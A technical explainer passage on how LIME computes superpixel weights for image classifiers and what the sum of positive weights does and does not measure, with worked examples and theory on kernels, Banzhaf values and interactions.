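# Summing positive LIME weights as a score for explanations of image classifiers

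## How LIME explains one prediction of an image classifier

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, it hides patches of one picture in many random combinations, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. This linear model assigns each patch a weight, which is positive if showing the patch tends to raise the output for the chosen class and negative if showing it tends to lower that output. Adding up the positive weights gives a single figure for the whole explanation, the positive-weight sum (S+), which requires almost no extra computation once LIME has run. Whether a higher sum means a better explanation depends on what the weights are, and therefore on how LIME computes them.

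In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. They defined explaining a prediction as presenting words or image regions that give a person some qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the output. They wanted explanations to help people decide whether to trust a prediction before acting on it, or a model before deploying it. Accuracy on test data is a poor guide to whether either can be trusted. For example, one text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out posts right. But LIME's explanation of one post attributed the decision to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data, which people could not have detected from its accuracy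 alone.

A LIME explanation is local, meaning that it covers one input. No short description of a network with millions of parameters holds for every picture, but a linear formula may approximate the network's behaviour around one picture. Ribeiro and colleagues require local fidelity, which means that the explanation has to match the model's behaviour near the input but not necessarily further away. For example, a patch of grass can matter a great deal for one photograph and hardly at all for the classifier in general. LIME is also model-agnostic, since it needs only the classifier's outputs.

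In the general form that Ribeiro and colleagues gave it, LIME picks from a family of simple models the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, g the simple model (the surrogate), L the error of g as a stand-in for f near the input, π the rule that settles what counts as near, and Ω a penalty on complexity. For images g is linear, and nearly everything of interest lies in how the software fills in the other terms.

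LIME is still widely used a decade later. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of its many variants, counts it "among the most prominent model-agnostic approaches" but lists fidelity and stability among its unresolved problems. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as widely used, and shows how badly it can perform on scanned pages.

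Those problems are one reason to want a score. LIME returns a full set of weights for any picture and any classifier, even when no linear formula approximates the classifier well, and the highlighted picture looks equally convincing either way. A person can apply some judgement to a single explanation, but needs a number to assess ten thousand of them or to choose between two ways of cutting up the image. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this from the start and suggested estimating how faithful each explanation is on the masked copies and showing the user the estimate.

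### From one picture to a thousand masked copies

LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives a careful account of this and the later steps. The default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around dense regions. The number of superpixels, d, depends on the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui treat about 100 as typical, and one of their illustrations has 72. A common alternative, SLIC, runs the k-means clustering algorithm in the same five dimensions and produces more compact patches.

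LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of superpixels, so the choice of segmentation affects everything that follows. Some behaviour can't be explained this way. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures as retro. No list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them.

LIME then makes masked copies of the image, 1,000 by default. For each copy, it tosses a fair coin for every superpixel and records the results as a vector z, where 1 means that the superpixel stays as it was and 0 means that LIME hides it. The first copy is always the intact original, with ones throughout. In the 2016 paper, LIME first drew at random how many superpixels to keep, so copies with only a few hidden came up regularly. Such copies almost never occur with fair coins, since the chance that a randomly masked copy of an image with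 100 superpixels has ten or fewer hidden is about 1.5 in 10^17.

Hiding a patch means painting something over it, and that something comes from the replacement image. If ξ is the original and ξ̄ the replacement image, a pixel u in superpixel j of copy i takes the value

x(i,u) = z(i,j) · ξ(u) + (1 − z(i,j)) · ξ̄(u)

By default, ξ̄ fills each superpixel with its mean colour. The user can choose a fixed colour instead, such as black. The 2016 paper used grey.

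A superpixel that is switched off therefore stays in the image in a flattened form. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) show that a network can still recognise an object when nearly all the superpixels are flattened. Inception v3 classified their photograph of a dog as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When they covered 10 of the photograph's 11 superpixels with mean colours, the network still classified it as an Eskimo dog, at 77%. The edges between flat patches trace the animal's outline, and a patch that was already nearly uniform hardly changes when filled with its mean colour. When Sokol and Flach used solid black for the same ten superpixels, the network's top prediction became Siberian husky, at 59%. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight different rules for the replacement colour, and also a generative model that fills each gap with plausible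 scenery.

The software next runs the classifier on every copy and stores its outputs. This step takes the most time. In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. By default, the software selects the five classes with the highest output on the original picture and uses the same copies to fit a separate surrogate for each, so one run produces five sets of weights for the same superpixels. Each positive-weight sum is calculated from the weights for one of these classes.

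### How local the fit is

Some copies resemble the original more than others, and the fit is meant to favour those. The locality kernel does this by assigning each copy a number between 0 and 1, here called its kernel value to keep it apart from the weights of the surrogate. The software measures the cosine distance between a copy's mask z and the all-ones mask of the original, that is, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If s of the d superpixels are off, the two vectors have an inner product of d − s and lengths √(d − s) and √d, and the distance comes to 1 − √(1 − s/d). The kernel value is then

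π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

with a default width ν of 0.25, a figure that both Garreau and Mardaoui and the documentation of the LIME software give. Only the share of hidden superpixels enters the formula. It makes no difference which ones they are, or how large.

A copy with exactly half its superpixels off is at a distance of 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293 from the original. Its weight is exp(−0.293² / (2 × 0.25²)) ≈ exp(−0.686) ≈ 0.50, half that of the untouched original.

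| Share of superpixels off | Kernel value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

The coin tosses fail to produce the copies near the top of the table. With 100 superpixels, about 96 copies in 100 have between 40 and 60 of them off, which puts their kernel values between 0.67 and 0.34, so the kernel does little to distinguish them. The original, at 1.00, contributes only about 1/500 of the total weight. "Local" is therefore a loose word for what LIME does with images by default, because the surrogate mostly describes the classifier's behaviour on half-hidden versions of the picture, and the original has little influence on it. Narrowing the kernel does not fix this. At a width of 0.1, the kernel value of a half-hidden copy drops to 0.014, but there are still no near copies, so the fit depends mainly on the few copies that happen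 to have the fewest superpixels off.

Sources differ on which distance LIME's kernel uses. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, use Euclidean distance, which grows with the number of hidden superpixels instead of their share. With the same width of 0.25 and half of 20 superpixels off, their formula gives a kernel value of about 10^−70. They conclude that almost every copy has a negligible effect on the fit, so the penalty term described below pulls the weights towards zero, and they attribute LIME's instability to this. Their arithmetic is correct for that kernel, but the image software uses cosine distance by default, which gives a value of 0.50, so their diagnosis does not apply there. Their other criticism, that masked copies are far from the original image, applies whichever kernel is used. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they found that the distance in pixel values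 between a masked copy and its original is around 0.7 times the length of the original taken as a vector.

### Fitting and showing the weights

The surrogate has the form g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, with an intercept w₀ and one weight for each superpixel. LIME chooses these numbers by weighted ridge regression, which means that it minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² + λ · Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the sum of the squared errors on all the copies, each error weighted by its copy's kernel value. The second part penalises large weights. Its strength λ is 1 by default, both in LIME and in scikit-learn's *Ridge*, the general-purpose routine LIME uses for the fitting.

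With 1,000 copies, the penalty makes each weight a little under 1% smaller. The kernel values add up to about 500, and a variable that is on half the time has a variance of 1/4, so the data influence each weight with a strength of roughly 500/4 = 125, compared with 1 for the penalty. Garreau and Mardaoui compare orders of magnitude, also conclude that the penalty is negligible, and set λ to zero in their analysis. Ignoring the penalty is safe as long as copies far outnumber superpixels and the kernel values are not tiny. It is no longer safe if a user cuts the number of copies to 100 to save time or switches to the Euclidean kernel at its narrow width.

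The 2016 version of LIME also limited each explanation to K superpixels. It selected them with the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then fitted weights for those K alone. K was 10 in the Inception example. Today's software keeps up to 100,000 superpixels by default, which in practice is all of them. Even background superpixels therefore get a weight, which is usually small but rarely exactly zero. These extra weights make little difference to someone looking at the picture, but they have a larger effect on the sum of the weights.

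The usual display shows only part of the explanation. The software sorts the superpixels by the size of their weights and by default marks the first five that are positive. Ribeiro and colleagues explained that they left out the negative ones because the positive superpixels give a sense of why the model would predict that the class is present. The display does not show how large the weights are, so a superpixel with a weight of 0.40 and one with a weight of 0.01 look alike if both are among the five. The software also returns the intercept, the surrogate's prediction for the intact picture and a measure of fit, but users have to retrieve these separately.

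Published work often departs from LIME's defaults. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of models that predict how authentic people judge an image to be, uses SLIC with at most 150 superpixels, 1,200 copies, the mean colour of the whole image as replacement, and a probability of 0.7 that a superpixel stays on. With that probability, an average of 30% of superpixels are hidden instead of 50%, so the copies are closer to the original. Weights from different set-ups are not necessarily comparable, even though the method is called LIME in each case.

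### A dog on a sofa

A small invented case makes the procedure easier to follow. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa in front of a wall, and the segmentation yields four superpixels: face, body, sofa and wall. Suppose also that the classifier's output for the class "dog" on any masked copy is exactly

f = 0.15 + 0.50 · face + 0.20 · body − 0.10 · sofa + 0.05 · wall

where each name stands for 1 if the superpixel is on and 0 if it is off. No real network is this tidy. The advantage of the invented one is that the right answer is known in advance: the face does most of the work, the body helps, the wall helps a little, and the sofa counts against "dog". With everything on, f is 0.80. With everything off it is still 0.15, because the classifier has to output something for a picture of four flat patches.

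Four superpixels allow only 16 different masks, so 1,000 copies would repeat each mask about 60 times. Six copies are enough to show how LIME works.

| Copy | Face | Body | Sofa | Wall | f | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | on | on | on | on | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | on | off | on | on | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| C | off | off | on | on | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| D | on | on | off | off | 0.85 | 0.50 |
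| E | off | on | off | on | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| F | on | off | off | off | 0.65 | 0.14 |

LIME receives only this table, not the formula that produced it. A and B differ only in the body, so the body's weight is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. B and C differ only in the face, so the face's weight is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Copy F shows only the face and has an output of 0.65, which leaves 0.15 for the intercept. Copy E shows the body and wall, so the wall's weight is 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.05. Copy C shows the sofa and wall, so the sofa's weight is 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.05 = −0.10. Copy D, which was not used to find these values, serves as a check. Its output of 0.85 equals 0.15 + 0.50 + 0.20, the sum of the intercept and the weights of the face and body.

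The regression finds the same weights. With the true weights, the surrogate reproduces every output exactly, so the sum of squared errors is zero, the lowest possible value. No other set of weights achieves this, because the six masks are varied enough to determine all five unknowns. The kernel values don't affect the result, because an error of zero stays zero whether it is multiplied by 0.14 or by 1.00. How loosely the software defines "local" matters only when the classifier is not linear in the superpixels, and a weight can then give a wrong impression of what f does.

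With the default penalty switched back on and the full 1,000 copies, the weights become about 0.495 for the face, 0.198 for the body, −0.100 for the sofa and 0.049 for the wall. The standard display would then mark the face, body and wall in the same way, though the face has ten times the weight of the wall.

### How people judge an explanation

There is no agreed measure of a good explanation. Telnoff and colleagues believe no single criterion is enough, and they measure several. The same criteria recur throughout the literature on LIME.

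Fit, written R², is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs on the masked copies that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 when the surrogate matches every output, as in the dog example without a penalty, and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average. The software computes R² on the same copies used for fitting, which makes it somewhat too high. For example, 100 weights fitted to 1,000 outputs of pure noise would reach an R² of about 0.10.

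Stability is how similar LIME's explanations are when it runs again on the same picture with different random masks. Telnoff and colleagues measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two runs order the superpixels by weight and is 1 when the orders are identical. If one run ranked the superpixels in the dog picture face, body, wall, sofa and the next ranked them face, wall, body, sofa, the correlation would be 0.8.

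The deletion test hides the original image's superpixels one after another, starting with the highest weight, and records the classifier's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects what the classifier relies on, the output should fall fast, so a small area under the curve is good. For the dog, the outputs are 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15, and the area is 0.23 with the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1.

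The insertion test starts from a fully masked picture and restores the superpixels in the same order. A larger area under the curve of outputs is better. The outputs for the dog are 0.15, 0.65, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, which give an area of 0.72. The output drops at the last step because the sofa is restored.

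## What the weight of a single superpixel measures

The classifier in the dog example was exactly linear in the four superpixels, so LIME's weights were simply its coefficients. A real network has no such coefficients, yet LIME returns a weight for every superpixel all the same. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what these numbers are. As the number of masked copies grows, the weights depend less and less on the coin tosses and settle at a limit. Without the small ridge penalty, the limit for superpixel j is

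w_j = (1/c) · ( σ₁ · E[π f] + σ₂ · E[π z_j f] + σ₃ · Σ_{k≠j} E[π z_k f] )

E is the average over all possible masks, and f, π and z_j have the same meanings as before. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width.

This formula depends on the classifier f only through averages of its outputs, so the weights are linear in f. If f is the sum of two functions, each of its weights is the sum of the corresponding weights for those functions. Doubling the output doubles every weight, and adding a constant to it changes only the intercept. Because a network's probabilities for all its classes add up to 1, any superpixel's weights sum to zero across the classes. A superpixel with a positive weight for "Eskimo dog" must therefore have a negative weight for some other class, perhaps "Siberian husky".

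The weights remain linear in the classifier's outputs under a ridge penalty, because for a given set of masks the ridge solution is a fixed matrix applied to those outputs. Feature selection breaks this linearity, as *GRALIS* (2026) points out. When the lasso or a similar procedure chooses which superpixels to keep, the choice depends on f, so no single linear rule covers all classifiers.

### How many copies the limit needs

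Garreau and Mardaoui also proved how many copies are enough. If the output never exceeds M in size, the whole vector of weights lies within a distance ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η, once the number of copies n satisfies

n ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · max(M, M²) · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of superpixels and ν the kernel width. (The full theorem has another condition, which matters only for enormous ε.) The seventh power means that doubling the number of superpixels multiplies the requirement by more than 128.

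With 100 superpixels, probabilities as outputs, the default width of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives about 10^51 copies. LIME makes 1,000. There are only about 10^30 different masks of 100 superpixels, so running the classifier on every one of them would give the exact limit with far less computation than the theorem requires. The ratio is even larger with ten superpixels, for which the formula gives about 10^44 copies but only 1,024 masks are possible.

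The theorem therefore establishes that a limit exists but gives almost no information about how close 1,000 copies come to it. According to the paper, the same proof is unlikely to give a much better rate. Ordinary regression theory gives a more useful estimate, a standard error of roughly 2r/√n for a weight, where r is the typical gap between the surrogate and the classifier. With 1,000 copies and a gap of 0.1, that is about 0.006.

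Tan and colleagues later derived an upper bound on the number of copies needed that takes the ridge penalty into account. It applies to the Euclidean kernel, which the image software does not use by default, and contains the factor 2^(8d), about 10^241 for 100 superpixels. For an equivalent procedure that builds the kernel into the drawing of the masks, their upper bound grows only with the fifth power of d, and they concluded that this procedure converges exponentially faster. But the difference between two upper bounds doesn't prove that one procedure is actually faster.

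### An average over half-hidden pictures

The limit formula becomes readable when the kernel is very wide, so that all copies count equally. The constant σ₃ then goes to zero, the other superpixels drop out, and what remains is

w_j = 2 · ( E[f given j on] − E[f] )

The weight of patch j is twice the difference between the average output over the copies that show the patch and E[f], the average over all copies. Since the patch is on in half the copies, E[f] lies midway between the average with the patch on and the average with it off. The weight therefore also equals E[f given j on] − E[f given j off], the average change in output from showing the patch when the other patches are on or off at random. For the dog, the average output is 0.475 over all masks and 0.725 over those with the face on. Twice the difference is 0.50, the face's coefficient.

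Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) briefly proves that least squares with equal weights on all subsets produces it, and credits the result to Hammer and Holzman (1992). The paper also covers RISE, another method that masks images at random, and describes it as reporting the average output with a patch included. With the same random masks, RISE would rank superpixels in the same order as LIME with a very wide kernel, though its scores can't be negative when f is a probability.

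LIME's default kernel has a finite width. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compared the matrix that turns a classifier's outputs into LIME weights with the matrix that turns them into Banzhaf values, and found a difference near zero for 10 to 25 features at the default settings. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the entries of both matrices shrink as features are added. With 25 features, the Banzhaf matrix has a total size of only about 0.002 on the measure used, so any reasonable approximation would look close. The comparison also used a somewhat wider kernel for images than the default that Garreau and Mardaoui give.

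At the other extreme, a kernel that counts only the original image and the copies with a single superpixel off gives each superpixel j the weight f(everything on) − f(everything on except j). This is the leave-one-out effect, the drop in output when only superpixel j is turned off. Many people probably take a LIME weight to mean exactly that. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* found numerically, without a proof, that LIME's weights approach this effect as the kernel narrows.

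In practice, narrowing the kernel does not achieve this, because the random masks include no such near copies. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) showed that LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 gave every feature in a table of wine measurements a weight of zero, because nearly all the kernel's weight fell on the original example. They instead draw partly faded patches close to the original, which makes the weights tend towards the gradient of the output.

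### Needed, redundant and interacting patches

An average effect can arise in very different ways, as three small classifiers show. Their weights can be calculated exactly when the kernel is very wide. Each classifier outputs 1 or 0 and depends on only a few superpixels, so all the others get a weight of zero.

Suppose the output is 1 only if all of p superpixels are on (AND). A random mask has all of them on with probability 1/2^p, so E[f] = 1/2^p. If superpixel j is already on, the other p − 1 must follow, so E[f given j on] = 1/2^(p−1). The weight is

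w_j = 2 · ( 1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p ) = 1/2^(p−1)

Now suppose that any one of the p superpixels is enough (OR). With superpixel j on, the output is always 1. Over all masks it is 1 unless every one of the p is off, so E[f] = 1 − 1/2^p. The weight is

w_j = 2 · ( 1 − (1 − 1/2^p) ) = 1/2^(p−1)

which is the same as before. The voting interpretation explains the coincidence. A superpixel changes the result of AND only when all the others are on, and it changes the result of OR only when all the others are off. With fair coins these two events are equally likely.

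The last classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two superpixels is on (parity). Its average output is 1/2 over all masks and also 1/2 over the masks with the first superpixel on, so the first superpixel has a weight of 0, and by symmetry so does the second. Switching either superpixel changes the output on every mask, but it raises the output as often as it lowers it. The reverse classifier, which outputs 1 when both superpixels are on or both are off, also has weights of 0, even though it outputs 1 for the original image.

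The fit follows from the same numbers. For AND, the output is 1 with probability 1/2^p, so its variance is (1/2^p)(1 − 1/2^p) = (2^p − 1)/4^p. The surrogate's predictions vary because p independent coins each contribute w_j times 0 or 1, and each coin has a variance of 1/4. Their total variance is p · w_j²/4 = p/4^p. Dividing the second by the first gives

R² = p / (2^p − 1)

OR has the same variance and weights, so it has the same fit. For parity, the surrogate predicts 0.5 for every copy and R² is 0.

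| Superpixels involved (p) | Weight of each, AND or OR | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Suppose one classifier recognises a dog only when both its face and body are visible, and another recognises it from either. LIME gives the face a weight of 0.5 in both cases. Yet hiding the face in the full picture lowers the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. It would therefore be wrong, for both classifiers, to read the weight as meaning that the output would fall by half without the face. A low R² indicates that a classifier isn't linear in the superpixels, but R² is the same for these two classifiers, so it can't be used to distinguish them either.

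The intercept can distinguish AND from OR. With p = 2 it is −0.25 for AND and +0.25 for OR, so the surrogate predicts 0.75 for the intact picture under AND and 1.25 under OR, while the true output is 1 in both cases. The intercept would be hard to use with a real network, though, because it combines the effects of every departure from linearity.

The last row of the table shows a more practical problem. If recognizing an object requires ten superpixels, each gets a weight of only about 0.002, even though hiding any one of them would destroy the prediction. Among 1,000 random copies, only about one shows all ten. The standard error of each weight is also about 0.002, so LIME could not reliably distinguish these superpixels from the background.

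The kernels used in practice change these results slightly. The next table gives the weight of each superpixel for p = 2. The two middle columns come from putting the default kernel into the limit formula, and the last column shows the leave-one-out effect.

| Classifier | Very wide kernel | Default kernel, 100 superpixels | Default kernel, 10 superpixels | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1 |
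| OR | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Parity | 0 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −1 |

With 100 superpixels, the difference between the default and the wide-kernel formula hardly matters. With ten, the default begins to separate the classifiers, but 0.58 and 0.42 are still poor estimates of effects of 1 and 0. Leave-one-out distinguishes all three, but it has the serious defect of giving redundant evidence no credit. If either the face or the body is enough, hiding only one of them changes nothing, so both get zero.

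This kind of redundancy occurs in real networks. In the husky photograph that Sokol and Flach used, the two most important superpixels are adjacent and have weights of 0.4 and 0.3. When the stronger one was already visible, showing the weaker one raised the probability of "Eskimo dog" from the 77% mentioned earlier to 81%, a gain of only 0.04 compared with its weight of 0.3. The rest of that weight probably comes from copies in which the stronger superpixel is hidden, though we can't confirm this by comparing only two masks.

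### Checks on digits and photographs

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the AND result on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their classifier was a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a chosen set is brighter than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They ran LIME five times for each shape, with 1,000 copies, the default penalty and black as the replacement. As the theory predicts, a shape inside one superpixel gave it a weight of about 1, and a shape spread over p superpixels gave each of them about 1/2^(p−1). These runs used the software's ordinary settings, so the agreement also shows how much the sample-size theorem overestimates the number of copies needed.

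The halving does not depend on how much of the shape each superpixel contains. If a single pixel of the shape falls across a boundary, the superpixel containing it gets as much weight as the one containing the rest. This is right for the detector, which needs every pixel of the shape, but it makes a weight a bad measure of how much relevant material a superpixel contains. The weight also depends on the replacement colour. If that colour is bright enough for the detector to still respond, switching the superpixel off has no effect and its weight is zero.

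The other case they solved exactly is a classifier that is linear in the pixels, f(x) = Σ λ_u x_u. The weight of a superpixel is then the sum of λ_u · (ξ_u − ξ̄_u) over its pixels, where ξ is the original and ξ̄ the replacement image, and the kernel width makes no difference. With the default mean-colour fill, if the coefficients λ_u are equal throughout a superpixel, the deviations from the mean cancel and the weight is exactly zero, however large the coefficients are. For example, if the classifier responded to the average brightness of a patch, LIME would give that patch no weight.

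The integrated gradients method follows a straight line from the replacement image to the original, averages the gradient of the output at each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. If f is linear, the sum of these values over a superpixel equals LIME's limit weight for it. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore tested how closely the two methods agree for neural networks. For 1,000 images from each of two collections, they compared the five superpixels with the highest positive weights under each method. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

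| Images | Network | Jaccard index, top 5 | Jaccard index, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) | 1 layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet challenge | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet challenge | DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet challenge | Inception v3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

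Two random lists of five out of 60 superpixels would score about 0.05, so even 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five, is well above chance. The lists agree almost perfectly for the one-layer network, but that network classified only 35% of its images correctly. They agree much less for the networks that people would want to explain, and the values of the weights differed considerably even where the lists overlapped. The agreement disappears for models built from decision trees, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

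The AND classifier shows why LIME and integrated gradients can agree on rankings but not on values. A smooth version of AND is the product z₁z₂…z_p, where each z can take any value between 0 and 1. All the z rise together along the straight path, and integrated gradients give each superpixel 1/p. LIME gives each one 1/2^(p−1). These values are equal for one or two superpixels, but for five, integrated gradients give 0.20 and LIME gives 0.06. Integrated gradients also give 1/p for a smooth version of OR and 0 for parity, so switching to them from LIME does not recover the missing distinction.

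### Surrogates with interaction terms

The distinction reappears if the surrogate has a term for each pair of patches. The interaction of two patches is

f(both on) − f(only the first on) − f(only the second on) + f(both off)

which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for parity. A surrogate with the extra term z₁z₂ reproduces all three classifiers exactly. AND is z₁z₂, OR is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ and parity is z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂. Patches that need each other have a positive interaction, and patches that can replace each other have a negative one. The single-patch coefficients change their meaning, though. In these formulas they give the effect of showing one patch when the other is off, which is 0 for AND and 1 for OR, so they are not comparable with ordinary LIME weights.

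The Faith-Banzhaf index is the natural extension of LIME to groups of superpixels. *SPEX* (2025) describes it as the most faithful polynomial approximation of a chosen degree when all masks count equally. At degree 1, it is the wide-kernel version of LIME. At degree 2, it adds a coefficient for each pair of superpixels. A picture with 100 superpixels has 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 masked copies are too few to determine that many coefficients by ordinary regression.

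In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this computation. They fit ensembles of decision trees to the outputs on masked inputs, then calculate the trees' interactions exactly without listing every possible pair. On 54 datasets, including images, their method came closer to the true interactions than the leading alternatives, often by orders of magnitude. Correcting the trees' remaining errors by sampling improved estimates of single weights but could worsen estimates of larger interactions, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. In one demonstration, 2,048 runs of the SigLIP-2 model were enough to map interactions between image patches and caption words, which separate scores for patches and words cannot represent.

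Sokol and Flach had already proposed replacing LIME's linear surrogate with a regression tree. A tree can easily represent AND, since each branch can test another patch. The usual way of growing trees picks one split at a time for its immediate gain, so parity is harder, because splitting on either patch gives no gain until the tree has split on the other.

*H-Sets* (2026) instead uses second derivatives, for image classifiers whose gradients are available. It finds pairs of features with large second derivatives and merges strongly interacting pairs into larger sets. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies the distinction between synergy and redundancy to training data, to find which training images jointly affect the prediction for a new one. The redundant images it identified resembled the new image, as they should. Its definition of synergy is only a heuristic, and for one picture of a frog it identified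 bird images as synergistic when they were redundant.

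## The positive-weight sum: definition, meaning and the case for it

Once LIME has fitted its surrogate, computing the positive-weight sum takes one line of code. It goes through the weights w₁ to w_d for the chosen class and adds up the positive ones:

S+ = Σⱼ max(wⱼ, 0)

The positive-weight sum, S+, leaves out the intercept w₀ and counts each negative weight as zero. The negative-weight sum, S- = Σⱼ max(−wⱼ, 0), adds up the sizes of the negative weights, also without the intercept. The net sum, S+ minus S-, is the sum of all the weights, and the absolute sum, S+ plus S-, is the sum of their absolute values.

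In the dog picture, the weights were 0.50 for the face, 0.20 for the body, −0.10 for the sofa and 0.05 for the wall. So S+ is 0.75, S- is 0.10, the net sum is 0.65 and the absolute sum is 0.85. LIME's default ridge penalty lowers S+ to 0.742.

### The largest rise the surrogate predicts

Each of these totals is a difference between two outputs of the surrogate. Take any mask z and compare it with the mask that hides everything. The intercept cancels, which leaves

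g(z) − g(all off) = Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

Since zⱼ is either 0 or 1, each term is either 0 or wⱼ and can't exceed max(wⱼ, 0). The whole sum therefore can't exceed S+. The mask that shows the superpixels with positive weights and hides all the others reaches that limit exactly, so

S+ = max over all masks of g(z) − g(all off)

S+ is the largest increase over the fully masked image that the surrogate predicts for any choice of superpixels to show. For the dog, the best choice is to show the face, body and wall and hide the sofa. The surrogate predicts 0.90 for this choice, compared with 0.15 for the fully masked image. It predicts 0.80 for the intact image, which is lower than 0.90 because the sofa is visible.

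Reversing the signs gives S- = g(all off) − min g. The lowest prediction for the dog is 0.05, for the sofa alone. The absolute sum is therefore the whole range of the surrogate's predictions, here from 0.05 to 0.90, and the net sum is the step from the fully masked picture to the intact one, here from 0.15 to 0.80. Adding the absolute and net sums counts S+ twice and cancels S-, so

S+ = (absolute sum + net sum) / 2

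which for the dog is (0.85 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.75.

The same identity can be written as S+ = [g(all on) − g(all off)] + S-, so S+ rises with S- when the difference between the two predictions is fixed. If the face had a weight of 0.55 and the sofa −0.15, with everything else unchanged, the predictions for the intact and the fully masked pictures would still be 0.80 and 0.15, but S+ would rise from 0.75 to 0.80. The score improves because the picture now contains more evidence against "dog" and more evidence for it to offset that. Few people would call that a better explanation, and a large absolute sum may be a sign that the prediction is fragile.

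All of this describes the surrogate g, and it applies to the classifier f only as far as g approximates f. The surrogate can predict larger rises than f can produce. For example, a majority classifier outputs 1 if at least two of three superpixels are on and 0 otherwise. Showing one superpixel changes the output only when exactly one of the other two is on, which happens half the time. With a very wide kernel, each weight is therefore 0.5, and S+ is 1.5. The surrogate's prediction can rise by 1.5, from −0.25 to 1.25, but the classifier's output can rise by at most 1.

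The excess grows with the number of superpixels. If each superpixel is coded as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, then with a very wide kernel its weight is twice the average of f times its code. A sum of weights is therefore twice the average of f times the total of the corresponding codes. For f between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when f is 1 for every positive total and 0 for every negative one, which is a majority vote. The maximum is about √(2d/π) for d superpixels, or about 8 for 100. Because S+ has no fixed maximum, a value of 0.9 may be near the top of the possible range or far below it.

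### All superpixels, the top few, or a share

Anyone who uses the score has to settle several details, and the choices can change which explanation wins.

The sum can include all the positive weights or only the K largest. By the same proof, the top-K sum is the largest rise that the surrogate predicts from showing at most K superpixels. In the dog example, this sum is 0.50 with K = 1, 0.70 with K = 2 and 0.75 with K = 3 or more. The restriction matters more with 100 superpixels, because it excludes dozens of small background weights that nobody looks at but that together noticeably increase the full sum.

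The top-K sum also corresponds to a picture that one can make and show to the network. Shah and Sheppard (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, made such pictures for cats, dogs and five kinds of flower. They kept the n superpixels with the highest positive weights, or fewer if fewer were positive, blocked out the rest, and gave the result to the Inception v3 network that LIME had explained. Precision on cats was 85% with one superpixel and 95% with 25. Precision on dogs was much lower with only a few superpixels but reached 90% with 25, when about half the original picture was visible.

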